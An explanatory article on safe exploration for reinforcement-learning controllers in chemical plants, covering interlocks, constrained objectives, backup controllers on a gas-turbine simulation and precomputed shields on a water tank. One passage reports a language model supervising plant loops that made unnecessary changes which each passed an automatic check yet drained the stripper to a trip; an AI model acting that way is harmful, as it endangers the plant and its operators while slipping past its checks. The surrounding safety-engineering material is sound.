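# Safe exploration in industrial process control with reinforcement learning

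## Why a learning controller can endanger a plant

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and observing the reward that follows. Chemical engineers have explored it for about a decade as a way to control plants, mainly because it can find a control rule without a complete set of equations for the process. To learn, the agent must try actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict, and in a plant such an action may overheat a reactor or overfill a vessel. Safe exploration methods let the agent continue to try actions while keeping the plant within its safe limits of temperature, pressure and level.

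### The control loop and its protective layers

In a plant's automatic control loop, sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and a controller compares each measurement with its target (the setpoint) and moves a valve to reduce the difference. The usual controller is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which calculates the valve position from the present error, the error accumulated over time and the rate at which the error is changing. Model predictive control (MPC), a more elaborate method, uses a mathematical model to predict the process over a window of time, optimises a short sequence of future actions, applies the first one and repeats the calculation at the next measurement. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes these two as arguably the most popular feedback strategies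 in chemical processes. PID control normally doesn't guarantee optimal operation. MPC can account for limits explicitly, but only as well as its model describes the plant.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes how these controllers are layered in a modern plant. Regulatory loops, typically PID, hold the process at its operating point. MPC coordinates those loops, and an optimiser above MPC chooses economic targets. Every layer depends on the process staying within its design range. Outside that range, the only automatic responses are alarms, which call the human operator, and a safety system that trips the plant as a last resort. Such a trip is an interlock, which is hard-wired or independently programmed to shut equipment down when a limit is reached, whatever the controllers are doing.

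### The Tennessee Eastman plant

Much research on plant control uses one simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Downs and Vogel (1993), in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*, described a plant in which gases react to form two liquid products. It has 12 valves to manipulate and 41 measurements. According to *Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques* (2022), the model follows an actual process of the Eastman Company, which altered some details to protect its proprietary rights. Martin-Villalba, Urquia and Shao, in *Implementations of the Tennessee Eastman Process in Modelica*, list five main units (a reactor, a separator, a stripper, a compressor and a mixer) and call the process open-loop unstable, which means that it drifts away from its operating point without a controller. The reactions also release heat, which speeds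 them up, so too little cooling can lead to thermal runaway.

Interlocks stop the simulated plant at the following limits, which Alhazmi gives for the revised version of the model now in common use.

| Quantity | The interlock trips the plant |
|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | at 3,000 kPa gauge (above atmospheric pressure) |
| Reactor temperature | at 175 °C |
| Reactor contents | below 2 m³ or above 24 m³ |
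| Separator contents | below 1 m³ or above 12 m³ |
| Stripper contents | below 1 m³ or above 8 m³ |

The plant can reach these limits without a learning agent. Alhazmi ran it under basic regulatory loops through 13 scenarios, each with three patterns of measurement noise, and the reactor-pressure interlock ended 15 of the 39 runs. In one, a change in reactant composition led to a trip about six hours into a 48-hour run. Adding conventional loops that correct the reactant composition and others that cut production as a limit approaches eliminated the trips. The loss of a feed was harmless at normal production but tripped the plant at maximum production. Whether an event or action is dangerous therefore depends on the plant's state, and an agent that is still learning moves the plant between states with little information about which ones are dangerous.

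### A learning agent in the loop

The agent either replaces a controller or changes the setpoints of the controllers below it. At each time step it observes the state of the plant, for example the 41 measurements, and chooses an action, such as a new position for each valve. It then receives a reward, a number that may reflect profit, energy use or distance from the setpoint. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. Because an action can help or harm much later, many agents also learn a critic, an estimate of the future reward from a given state or action. The agent uses the critic to improve its policy and corrects the critic as it gains experience.

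None of this works unless the agent tries actions other than those it currently estimates to be best. An agent with a fixed list of actions often uses the epsilon-greedy rule, taking the action the critic rates highest with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. For continuous actions, such as valve positions, a common method is to add random noise to the policy's chosen action. Alhazmi's simulated loops act every 36 seconds, or 100 times an hour, and at that rate an agent with ε = 0.1 would take about ten random actions an hour.

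The start of training is the most dangerous period because two problems compound each other. Designers usually set the randomness high at first and reduce it as learning progresses. The critic also begins with arbitrary estimates, so even the action it rates highest is little better than a guess. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports this pattern in a simulation where agents trained for five million interactions from each of ten random starting points. Without protection, they at first violated the safety limits for almost the entire episode, and only later learned to keep violations low. With a safety correction, which changes an unsafe action before it takes effect, violations stayed close to zero. These results don't measure the risk in a reactor, but training there would also begin with an untrained policy and a high level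 of randomness.

Process engineers also disturb plants on purpose to learn about them, but they do it cautiously. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) used a small random test signal (±0.2) on the purge gas setpoint of the Tennessee Eastman plant. A test signal on a temperature would have risked thermal runaway, whereas the purge signal left the interlock limits untouched. Choosing a safe signal took prior knowledge of the plant, which an agent that explores all its actions at random lacks unless somebody supplies it.

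### The constrained learning problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. A plant adds the condition that certain variables stay within their limits:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i(s_t)\le d_i\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } t$$

Here π is the policy, 𝔼 is the expected value when the agent follows that policy, *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂, … are the rewards at successive time steps, *s*ₜ is the state at time step *t*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each *c*ᵢ is a safety variable and *d*ᵢ is its limit. For the Tennessee Eastman plant, one *c*ᵢ is the reactor pressure, with a limit of 3,000 kPa, and another is the temperature, with a limit of 175 °C. Each of the three vessels adds an upper and a lower limit, for a total of eight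 constraints (a lower limit fits the formula with its signs reversed). A constraint violation is a time step at which one of these constraints is not met.

The formula requires every constraint to hold at every step, but much of the research literature uses a weaker requirement. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) describe the standard version in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. Each unsafe event adds to a running cost, and only the expected total must stay below a threshold. They describe limits that hold at every step as a stricter requirement that is difficult for learning and that designers often enforce with a mechanism outside the agent.

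*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between hard safety, which means no violation at any time step, and statistical safety, which means that the constraints hold on average. A chance constraint, which requires limits to hold with a stated probability, is also statistical unless that probability is one. A policy that completes 99 batches and overheats the hundredth meets an average limit of one violation per hundred batches. If a continuous plant with a decision every 36 seconds has a 99.9% probability of staying within limits at each step, it will have about five violations on average over the 4,800 steps in 48 hours.

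Bloor and colleagues also distinguish safety in training, while the agent explores, from safety in deployment, when the finished policy runs the plant. They judge that process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, while the standard constrained methods mainly offer statistical safety once the policy has finished learning. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEPLOY-RL* that existing safe-learning methods address safety in training but assume it in deployment. They attribute the rarity of reinforcement learning in working plants to the lack of a certificate for finished policies. The two papers classify some of the same algorithms differently, but they disagree less than this suggests, because an algorithm that limits the average number of violations while the policy improves gives some protection in training without providing hard safety.

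Jang and colleagues propose testing a trained policy against simulated disturbances, then approving it, rejecting it or abstaining, in which case PID control or MPC runs the process instead. In simulations of papermaking and of the Tennessee Eastman plant, 4.4% of the policies approved by this test still failed, compared with 8.6% for the best competing test. These results are useful evidence about deployment, but the method does not protect a plant while the agent learns on it, because the testing happens only after training.

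### Why a penalty in the reward falls short

The simplest way to teach an agent about limits is to subtract a penalty, such as β · max(0, *c* − *d*), from the reward whenever the process exceeds a limit, where β sets the severity. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then train the agent. Bloor and colleagues object that a suitable β can be difficult to find and that the method does not guarantee that the agent will strictly respect the limits.

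If β is too small, the agent can do best by risking a violation. Suppose that running the reactor at a higher pressure earns one extra unit of reward per step but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of a violation. If the penalty is below 1,000 units, the expected loss is smaller than the gain, so the agent does best by taking the risk, ignoring the production lost afterwards. A similar tradeoff exists in the Tennessee Eastman plant, where the most economical steady operation is at the highest reactor pressure that the operating limits allow. Alhazmi's reference was a conventional controller tuned for the plant's economics. In the 15 runs with severe disturbances, it let the pressure peak at 2,797 kPa on average, about 200 kPa below the level that trips a shutdown.

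Delay weakens the penalty further. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a step of 36 seconds, a penalty that arrives six hours after the action that caused it counts for about 0.24% of its nominal size. A discount factor closer to one reduces this effect but usually makes learning slower and noisier.

Even with a larger β, the agent must exceed the limit to learn about the penalty. If the limit is the trip pressure, the penalty is zero at both 2,700 and 2,999 kPa, so the agent receives no sign of the limit until the pressure has passed it. One such event is rarely enough for a critic to learn which earlier actions caused it. More refined methods, which adjust the penalty during training, have the same problem. In the version that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, a weight λ on violations is updated by the rule λ ← λ + α(*J* − *d*), where *J* is the expected total cost under the current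 policy, *d* the permitted total and α a step size. The weight rises when *J* exceeds *d* and falls when *J* is below *d*, so an agent that starts with too low a weight must break the constraint before the weight rises. These violations take only computing time in a simulator, but in a plant each one is an actual excess of pressure or temperature.

An engineer could start the penalty at a lower pressure, say 2,800 kPa, so that it applies some way before the trip. This is sensible and helps, but the penalty changes the agent's behavior only through learning. It doesn't affect the actions the agent takes at random, because the agent chooses those without regard to reward.

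### Why the interlock falls short

Unrestricted exploration is unsafe even in a plant with good interlocks, because a trip carries risks of its own. Alhazmi points out that a shutdown loses production and takes the plant through shutdown and start-up, the transients in which process-safety incidents concentrate. An agent that trips the plant every few hours would repeatedly put it through these transients. It would also learn little about long-term operation, because few of its runs would last.

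The interlock is also the last automatic defence, and engineers provide it for rare events. If an interlock fails once in every hundred times it has to act, and it has to act once a year, it will fail once a century on average. If an exploring agent forced it to act once a day, the same interlock would fail between three and four times a year. Simulation tends to hide this weakness. The interlocks in the Tennessee Eastman simulation act on the true state of the simulated plant and never fail, whereas a real interlock depends on an instrument that may be wrong.

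Finally, an action may cause a violation hours later, because some variables, particularly vessel contents, can change slowly. In one of Alhazmi's runs, a language model supervising the regulatory loops made a series of unnecessary changes to the plant. Every change passed an automatic check, but the stripper drained to its low-level trip 16.5 hours into the run. Some states within the limits are already unrecoverable, meaning that no sequence of actions from them is certain to avoid a violation. An interlock cannot distinguish these states from ordinary ones, because it compares only the present value of a variable with its limit.

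## A gas turbine simulation: telling recoverable states from unrecoverable ones

To keep an exploring agent out of unrecoverable states, designers need a way to recognise them before the agent enters one. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) proposed a method for industrial plants and tested it on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. The researchers worked at Siemens, which builds gas turbines, and took the problem from turbine control. Operators want as much power as possible, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine.

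### Safe, critical and unrecoverable states

The definitions start from a transition, a single step from one state to the next, which is fatal if its reward falls below a chosen threshold τ. Every state then belongs to one of three classes:

- In an **unrecoverable** state, no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur. The paper's own word is "supercritical".
- In a **critical** state, the agent can still avoid every fatal transition, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to an unrecoverable state.
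- In a **safe** state, no available action is fatal or leads to an unrecoverable state.

A car that needs 30 metres to stop is in an unrecoverable state when it is 20 metres from a wall, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. At 35 metres its state may be critical, because it can still avoid the wall if it brakes at once but not if it waits.

Hans and colleagues grade actions in the same way. They call an action fatal if it has any chance of producing a fatal transition. A safe policy takes only safe actions in safe states, and from any critical state it returns the plant to a safe one in a finite number of steps without a fatal transition. The method requires that such a policy exists and that exploration starts in a safe state.

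### A turbine in two equations

The simulation, BurnSim, has two state variables, the fuel *f* (from 0 up to but not including 1) and the humming *h* (zero or more). At each step the agent can decrease the fuel by 0.05, keep it or increase it by 0.05. The humming and the reward then follow from the new fuel level:

$$h_{t+1}=\max\!\left(2f_{t+1}h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right)\qquad r_t=4f_{t+1}^2-\left(\frac{h_{t+1}-f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2$$

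Each step multiplies the humming *h* by 2*f*, so it grows when the fuel *f* is above 0.5 and shrinks when it is below, down to a floor of *f*/5. The first term of the reward increases with output, and the second subtracts a penalty for humming above the floor. A reward below −1 is fatal, and rearranging the formula shows that this happens when *h* exceeds *f*/5 + 5√(1 + 4*f*²).

The difficulty is that the reward gives almost no warning. The following example is calculated from these equations and does not appear in the paper. Suppose the turbine is running at *f* = 0.9 and the agent cuts the fuel at every step, starting from a humming of either 0.8 or 0.7.

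| Fuel | Fatal if humming exceeds | Humming, starting from 0.8 | Humming, starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10.48 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 10.03 | 1.36 | 1.19 |
| 0.80 | 9.59 | 2.18 | 1.90 |
| 0.75 | 9.16 | 3.26 | 2.86 |
| 0.70 | 8.74 | 4.57 | 4.00 |
| 0.65 | 8.33 | 5.94 | 5.20 |
| 0.60 | 7.93 | 7.13 | 6.24 |
| 0.55 | 7.54 | 7.84 (fatal) | 6.86 |
| 0.50 | 7.17 | – | 6.86 |
| 0.45 | 6.82 | – | 6.18 |

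The two starting states have almost the same reward, about 3.22 and 3.23. When the humming starts at 0.8, the reward is still above 1 after four cuts, but the seventh cut gives a reward of −1.18, which is fatal. The same cuts succeed when the humming starts at 0.7. The margin is narrowest at *f* = 0.50, after which the humming dies away.

No other sequence of actions would save the turbine in the first case. While the fuel is above 0.5, every step multiplies the humming by more than one, so pausing or increasing the fuel on the way down only leaves more humming when the turbine reaches *f* = 0.55. If the fuel never comes down to 0.55, the humming grows until it passes the limit, whatever the fuel level.

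At a fuel level of *f* = 0.9, states are recoverable only up to a humming of about 0.73, although the reward does not become fatal until humming reaches 10.48. Only about the lowest 5% of non-fatal humming values at this fuel level are recoverable.

### The backup controller and the safety function

Hans and colleagues use two components to tell recoverable states from unrecoverable ones. The first is a backup controller, a trusted controller that takes over and returns the plant to a known, safe region. The second is a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward that will occur if the agent takes a given action in a given state and the backup controller then runs the plant. If this estimate is below τ, the agent may not take the action.

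In one experiment, the backup controller was a simple rule that increases the fuel when *f* is 0.4 or less and decreases it otherwise. It stands in for the cautious controller that an existing plant might already have. In the example, it makes the same series of fuel cuts as in the table. The lowest reward along the way is −0.83 from a starting humming of 0.7, and −1.40 from 0.8 if the simulation continues past the first fatal step. The safety function therefore separates two states whose immediate rewards differ by less than 0.01.

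Engineers can rarely write down such a function in advance, so the agent learns it during exploration. After the agent tries an action, the backup controller brings the plant back, and the agent records the lowest reward along the way as one data point for that state and action. It then fits a quadratic curve to nearby data points to estimate the function for actions it hasn't tried. These estimates are extrapolations, and an overly optimistic one would allow a fatal action.

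The estimate depends on the quality of the backup controller as well as on the plant. A weak controller may fail to rescue the plant from a state that a better one could handle, and the safety function will then rule out actions from which the plant could recover. These errors limit what the agent can learn but don't endanger the plant.

### Learning a backup controller from the worst reward to come

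Where no trusted controller exists, the agent has to learn one. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable for this because it maximises a sum of rewards, in which a few steps of high output can outweigh one fatal step. Hans and colleagues changed the Bellman equation, the rule that links the value of an action now to the value of the best action at the next step, so that it maximises the minimum reward instead:

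$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a)=\min_{s'}\ \min\Big[R^{a}_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'}\,Q^*_{\min}(s',a')\Big]$$

*R* is the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ with action *a*. The inner minimum is the smaller of this reward and the lowest reward that the best later actions would produce. The outer minimum is the value for the worst possible next state. A state is recoverable if its best action has a value of at least τ. Together, the recoverable states form a control invariant set, which means that from any state in the set, some permitted action can keep the plant inside it.

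The equation also has a useless solution, which the paper alludes to when it mentions a "non-trivial" one. If *Q* is −100 for every state and action, and no reward is that low, both sides of the equation are −100. Every state of the plant is then classed as fatal. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues analysed the same problem for a continuous-time version of the equation in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018). The usual repeated calculation reaches the right answer only from a suitable starting point. They showed that discounting the future leaves a single solution, which the calculation reaches from any starting point. Discounting also makes it possible to use standard learning algorithms, which need no model of the plant. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a 2019 paper by Fisac, one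 of Akametalu's co-authors, with the discount that made the equation learnable in this way.

Discounting has a price, because it can move the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states. A recent version of the equation appears in the work of Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*. With the signs reversed to suit BurnSim, and with *g* as the margin by which the reward exceeds −1, it reads:

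$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\,\min\Big[g(s),\ \max_{a}V(s')\Big]$$

A negative *V* marks a state as unrecoverable. For the state with *f* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8, cutting fuel at every step gives *V* = −0.19 when γ is 0.99, which correctly marks the state as unrecoverable. When γ is 0.95, *V* is +0.56 and the state is wrongly classified as safe, because the high rewards of the first few steps outweigh a fatal failure seven steps away. (These figures, too, are a calculation and not a published result.) *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) raises the same objection to earlier discounted methods and proposes a form that does not move the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states. The choice of γ therefore affects safety in a plant where danger develops over hours.

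### Exploring level by level

In principle, the safety function and the backup controller are enough for safe exploration. Hans and colleagues added a fixed order of exploration so that the agent moves outward gradually from the states it knows. The starting state has level 0. If the agent tries a new action in a state of level *l* and discovers a new state, the new state gets level *l* + 1. A state discovered while the backup controller is in charge gets the same level as the state before it.

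The agent tries every action that the safety function permits in all states of the current level before moving to the next level. It stops when no permitted actions remain or when it has enough data to calculate a good policy. This order limits how far the safety function must extrapolate, because most new actions start close to states that already have data.

The agent must also be able to return to a state with untried actions. For a small process without randomness, it can record every known state and transition in a graph and search it for a path. In a larger or random process, similar states have to share a node, and one action may lead to several nodes, so a simple path search no longer works. Hans and colleagues solved this by treating the return as a separate, small reinforcement learning problem, with a reward of 1 for reaching a target state and 0 otherwise.

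### What the two experiments found

The first experiment combined the fixed backup rule with graph search. In the second, the agent learnt its backup controller from 324 recorded transitions made by a teacher and used reinforcement learning to plan its routes. Neither experiment produced a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the state space.

The authors then calculated policies from the collected data. Dynamic programming, which works backwards through the recorded transitions, achieved an average reward of 1.164 with the data from the first experiment and 1.132 with the data from the second. Neural fitted Q-iteration, which trains a neural network on the same data, reached 1.166 with both, which matches the best possible policy to three decimal places. According to the equations, the fixed backup rule would end up alternating between fuel levels of 0.40 and 0.45 and earn 0.725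 per step. No constant fuel level can earn more than 1 per step in the long run. The best policy must therefore repeatedly raise the fuel above 0.5 and lower it again in time, and learning to do this safely requires data from close to the boundary.

The agent explored a smaller area in the second experiment. Hans and colleagues attribute this to the short recording, which produced a weaker backup controller and so made the safety function rule out actions unnecessarily early. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in how the agent planned its journeys and grouped similar states, so they don't isolate the cause. Two successful experiments without randomness also provide little evidence of how often the method would fail elsewhere.

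### From two variables to a real plant

BurnSim has two state variables, three actions and deterministic dynamics, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The Tennessee Eastman plant is far larger, and its measurements are noisy. Hans and colleagues listed random processes, large numbers of variables and the error of the safety function as open problems.

Their definition of danger is also questionable because, as García and Fernández (2014) object in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, it ties risk to reward. In BurnSim, the permitted humming rises from 5.0 with no fuel to 10.48 at *f* = 0.9 because income from higher output offsets the penalty, but higher income doesn't make a real combustion chamber sturdier. Separate limits on each physical variable, as in the constrained problem described earlier, avoid this.

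García and Fernández kept the backup controller but changed what triggers it. Their agent stores the states it has experienced and treats any state too far from all of them as risky, and an existing controller then takes over. They tested this in a business simulation with 12 state variables and 10 continuous decisions. Small and medium amounts of random exploration caused no bankruptcies, but performance remained weak. More exploration led to a nearly optimal policy but also a few bankruptcies. The method therefore handles more variables, but distance from past experience is only a rough measure of danger, and the risk of harm depends on how much random exploration the designer allows.

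Solving the minimum-reward equation exactly becomes impractical as variables are added. Akametalu and colleagues solve it on a grid. With 100 points per variable, a grid has 10,000 points for two variables but 10⁸² for the 41 measurements of the Tennessee Eastman plant. Zhang and colleagues replace the grid with two neural networks. One learns the worst harm to come, and the other, called the backup actor, learns the action that minimises it. They first applied the method to an object that must stay within one unit of the centre and has limited acceleration and braking. Of 4,096 starting states within that limit, 350 were already unrecoverable. The trained system kept the object within the limit from all the others. They then applied the method to a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which kept clear of protected areas in 99.95% of its walks.

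The backup actor also supplied useful training data. When Zhang and colleagues left out the runs in which it controlled the object, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to about 84% on average, with large differences between training attempts. Without those runs, the network had to judge rescue actions it had rarely seen. The method also learns from unsafe transitions, which are acceptable in a simulator but not in a reactor. It assumes deterministic dynamics, and Zhang and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. It scales far beyond the 2008 method but drops that method's aim of never observing a fatal transition.

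Randomness is a problem for these definitions. If any chance of a fatal transition makes an action fatal, and disturbances can occasionally be very large, every state in a real plant is unrecoverable. Akametalu and colleagues assume that disturbances have a known maximum size and plan for the worst of them. *RECREG* (2026) instead accepts a small probability of failure and uses a learnt backup policy to determine which states meet that standard. The backup policy only has to be good enough from the initial states, not the safest possible, and more actions are permitted as it improves. This matches what Hans and colleagues observed with their short recording.

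Another line of work replaces the extrapolated safety function with one that includes an error margin. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent starts from a set of states known to be safe and enlarges it step by step, much as in level-based exploration. It admits a new state *s* only if some known state *s*′ satisfies

$$\ell(s')-L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert\ \ge\ h_{\text{safe}}$$

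where ℓ is a cautious lower estimate of the safety value, *L* is the fastest rate at which that value can change with distance, and *h*ₛₐ𝒻ₑ is the required minimum. If the known state is 1 unit above the minimum and *L* is 2, every state within a distance of 0.5 qualifies. The agent then stays safe throughout exploration with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. The guarantee holds only if the starting set really is safe and *L* is not too small, and an engineer has to supply both.

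Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, base safety on the ability to return from wherever exploration leads. They proved that finding the best exploration policy among those guaranteed to be safe is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Their practical algorithm searches only some of these safe policies, so it keeps the guarantee but may explore less than it could. *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (2021) relaxes the definition and treats a state as unrecoverable if no *known* policy can save it. A log of past runs is enough to apply this definition, but if the analysis divides states too finely, every state in a failed run appears unrecoverable.

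Siemens did use reinforcement learning on gas turbines, but with a different approach. *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control* (Hans, 2014) describes a design in which the learnt policy only selects how fuel is split between parts of the burners, while conventional controllers carry out the change. A separate program calculates new policies from stored turbine data. The thesis still listed using its methods on an actual system as future work. By 2017, Siemens had a learning controller in pilot operation on large turbines in the United States and South Korea (Siemens, 2017). Udluft, a co-author of the 2008 paper, explained in the same source that a turbine would have had to run for about 100 years to supply the data that reinforcement learning normally required at the time. Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner*, a later product, also uses methods that learn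 from a small amount of recorded data.

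## A water tank: blocking unsafe actions with a precomputed shield

The agent on the simulated gas turbine had to learn by experience where the unrecoverable states begin. If engineers can describe a plant beforehand, even roughly, a computer can work this out before the agent takes its first action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated hot-water tank in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their program calculates a shield, a safety correction that allows only actions that an advance analysis of the plant found safe.

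### The tank and its rules

The tank holds 100 litres. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that the designers don't know, so the agent has to learn which levels are cheap. Its only control is an inlet valve, which it sets to open or closed once a second. It must follow three rules:

- The tank must never overflow.
- The tank must never run dry.
- After the valve changes position, it must keep the new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

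The flows are uncertain. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and when it is closed, nothing flows in. Either way, 0 to 1 litre flows out every second. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre a second while it is closed.

Alshiekh and colleagues write the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

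$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level}>0)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}(\text{level}<100)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed})\rightarrow(\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big)\ \wedge\ \cdots$$

**G** means "at every step" and **X** means "at the next step". Under the third part, a valve that is open now and closed at the next step must stay closed for the two steps after that. A fourth part, not shown here, similarly requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more steps.

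### From rules to a game

A standard procedure turns the formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. The valve rule needs six states, one for each combination of valve position (open or closed) and seconds left before the valve may move again (two, one or zero). Another state, the error state, records that a rule has been broken.

A second automaton is a coarse model of the plant. For each level and valve position, it lists the levels that may come next. It contains no probabilities, and it leaves out the heater because energy use doesn't affect overflow. It must still include every change in level the real tank can undergo.

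The program then combines the two automata, so that each state pairs a valve condition with a water level. The result has 602 states, which is consistent with six valve conditions at each of 100 levels, plus the error state and one state for behavior the model rules out.

The program treats the combined system as a game between two players. The agent chooses the valve position, and an opponent called the environment chooses the flows within their ranges. The agent loses if the tank ever enters the error state. A strategy that wins against the worst possible flows also keeps the tank safe under any other flows in those ranges.

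*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how to solve such a game by working backwards. The calculation starts with the unsafe states. It then adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can force the plant into a state already on the list, and repeats this until it finds no more. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the game. For a tank that is nearly full, with levels in whole litres, the steps are:

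1. A level of 100 litres is unsafe.
2. At 98 or 99 litres, with the valve bound to stay open for one more second, the inflow can raise the level to 100 or more. These states are unrecoverable.
3. At 96 or 97 litres, with two more seconds to go, the tank can reach one of the states from step 2. These states are unrecoverable too.
4. At 94 litres, with the valve closed and free to move, opening it can lead to 96 litres with two more seconds to go. Leaving it closed is harmless, so the state is safe, but the shield must block the action "open".

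The states that never join the list make up the winning region *W*, which is a control invariant set. In each of them the shield permits

$$\{a:\ \text{every state that may follow action } a \text{ lies in } W\}$$

and this set always contains at least one action. The table shows the result for a valve that is free to move. Alshiekh and colleagues give the thresholds of 4 and 93 litres, and the other values follow from the same calculation.

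| Valve now | Only "open" permitted | Both permitted | Only "closed" permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 litre | 2–93 litres | 94–99 litres |
| Open | 1–3 litres | 4–97 litres | 98–99 litres |

### A nearly full tank, second by second

Suppose the valve is closed and the agent proposes to open it. One litre decides whether the shield agrees:

| Time after opening | From 93 litres, fastest rise | From 94 litres, fastest rise | From 94 litres, slowest rise |
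|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| 1 s | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| 2 s | 97 | 98 | 94 |
| 3 s | 99, valve may close | 100, overflow | 94, valve may close |

At 94 litres the tank has room for 6 more, so an alarm based on the current level would not sound. A check that predicts the level only one second ahead would also allow the valve to open, because 96 litres is within the limit. But two seconds after the valve opens, the level could be 98 litres, and no acceptable action would remain, because keeping the valve open might overflow the tank and closing it would break the valve rule. The shield can therefore prevent this only by acting before the valve opens.

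The right-hand column shows that the shield also blocks some harmless actions. Opening the valve at 94 litres does no harm if the flows happen to balance, but the shield blocks it because the flows are not known in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that it blocks an action only if, in some plant consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation that no later action can reliably prevent. The amount of blocking therefore depends on how tightly the model describes the plant. With a largest inflow of *q* litres per second, the shield allows the valve to open at levels up to 99 − 3*q* litres, which is 93 when *q* is 2 but only 90 when *q* is 3.

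### Before or after the agent's choice

A designer can place the shield before or after the agent. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, comes before the agent and gives it a list of permitted actions to choose from. When the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed, the list contains only "closed". The list also restricts the agent's random actions, which a penalty in the reward cannot do.

A post-posed shield, or post-shield, acts after the agent has proposed an action. If the agent proposed "open" at 95 litres, the shield would send "closed" to the valve instead. The proposed action would then differ from the executed action, the one that reaches the plant. This difference affects what the agent learns, a problem covered in a later section.

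Könighofer and colleagues compare pre-shields and post-shields in practice. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with almost any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that was trained without the shield. Replacing actions can slow down exploration, so Könighofer and colleagues suggest choosing a safe action close to the proposed one. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. This makes no difference for the tank, since the valve has only two positions.

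Both placements preserve the mathematical guarantees of ordinary learning algorithms, provided that the shield's rule for restricting or replacing actions stays fixed during learning and the agent can observe the shield's state. If the tank's agent observed only the water level, it would lack the information to explain why the valve sometimes moved on request and sometimes didn't.

### The tank experiment

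To test the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues built a simulated tank whose energy use has several local minima, so an agent can settle on a level that uses less energy than nearby levels but more than the best one. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, each with and without a post-shield. When estimating future reward, Q-learning uses the best-rated next action, while SARSA uses the next action the agent actually takes. A desktop computer calculated the shield in less than a second.

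All the agents found an optimal policy, and the shielded ones found it much sooner. The researchers plotted the reward per episode but didn't report how many times the tank overflowed or ran dry, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the unshielded agents would have done. The shielded agents couldn't do any harm as long as the simulated flows stayed within the ranges in the model. The experiment therefore tested learning speed and didn't test how well the shield works when the model is incorrect.

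The speed-up depends on the task. In the same paper, a shielded agent steering a simulated car around a block learnt faster and never crashed, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, however, the shield prevented violations but didn't change learning performance. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shielded agent gathers more of its experience in safe states, which helps most when rewards are rare. They add that a restrictive shield can slow learning, because the agent sometimes learns something useful about its task from unsafe states.

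### What happens when the model is wrong or too large

The guarantee holds only if the plant behaves as the model predicts. If the real inflow reached 2.5 litres per second, the shield would still let the valve open at 93 litres, and with no outflow the tank would reach 100.5 litres after three seconds. The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements. If the level gauge reads 3 litres too low, the shield lets the valve open at a true level of 96 litres, and the tank may overflow two seconds later.

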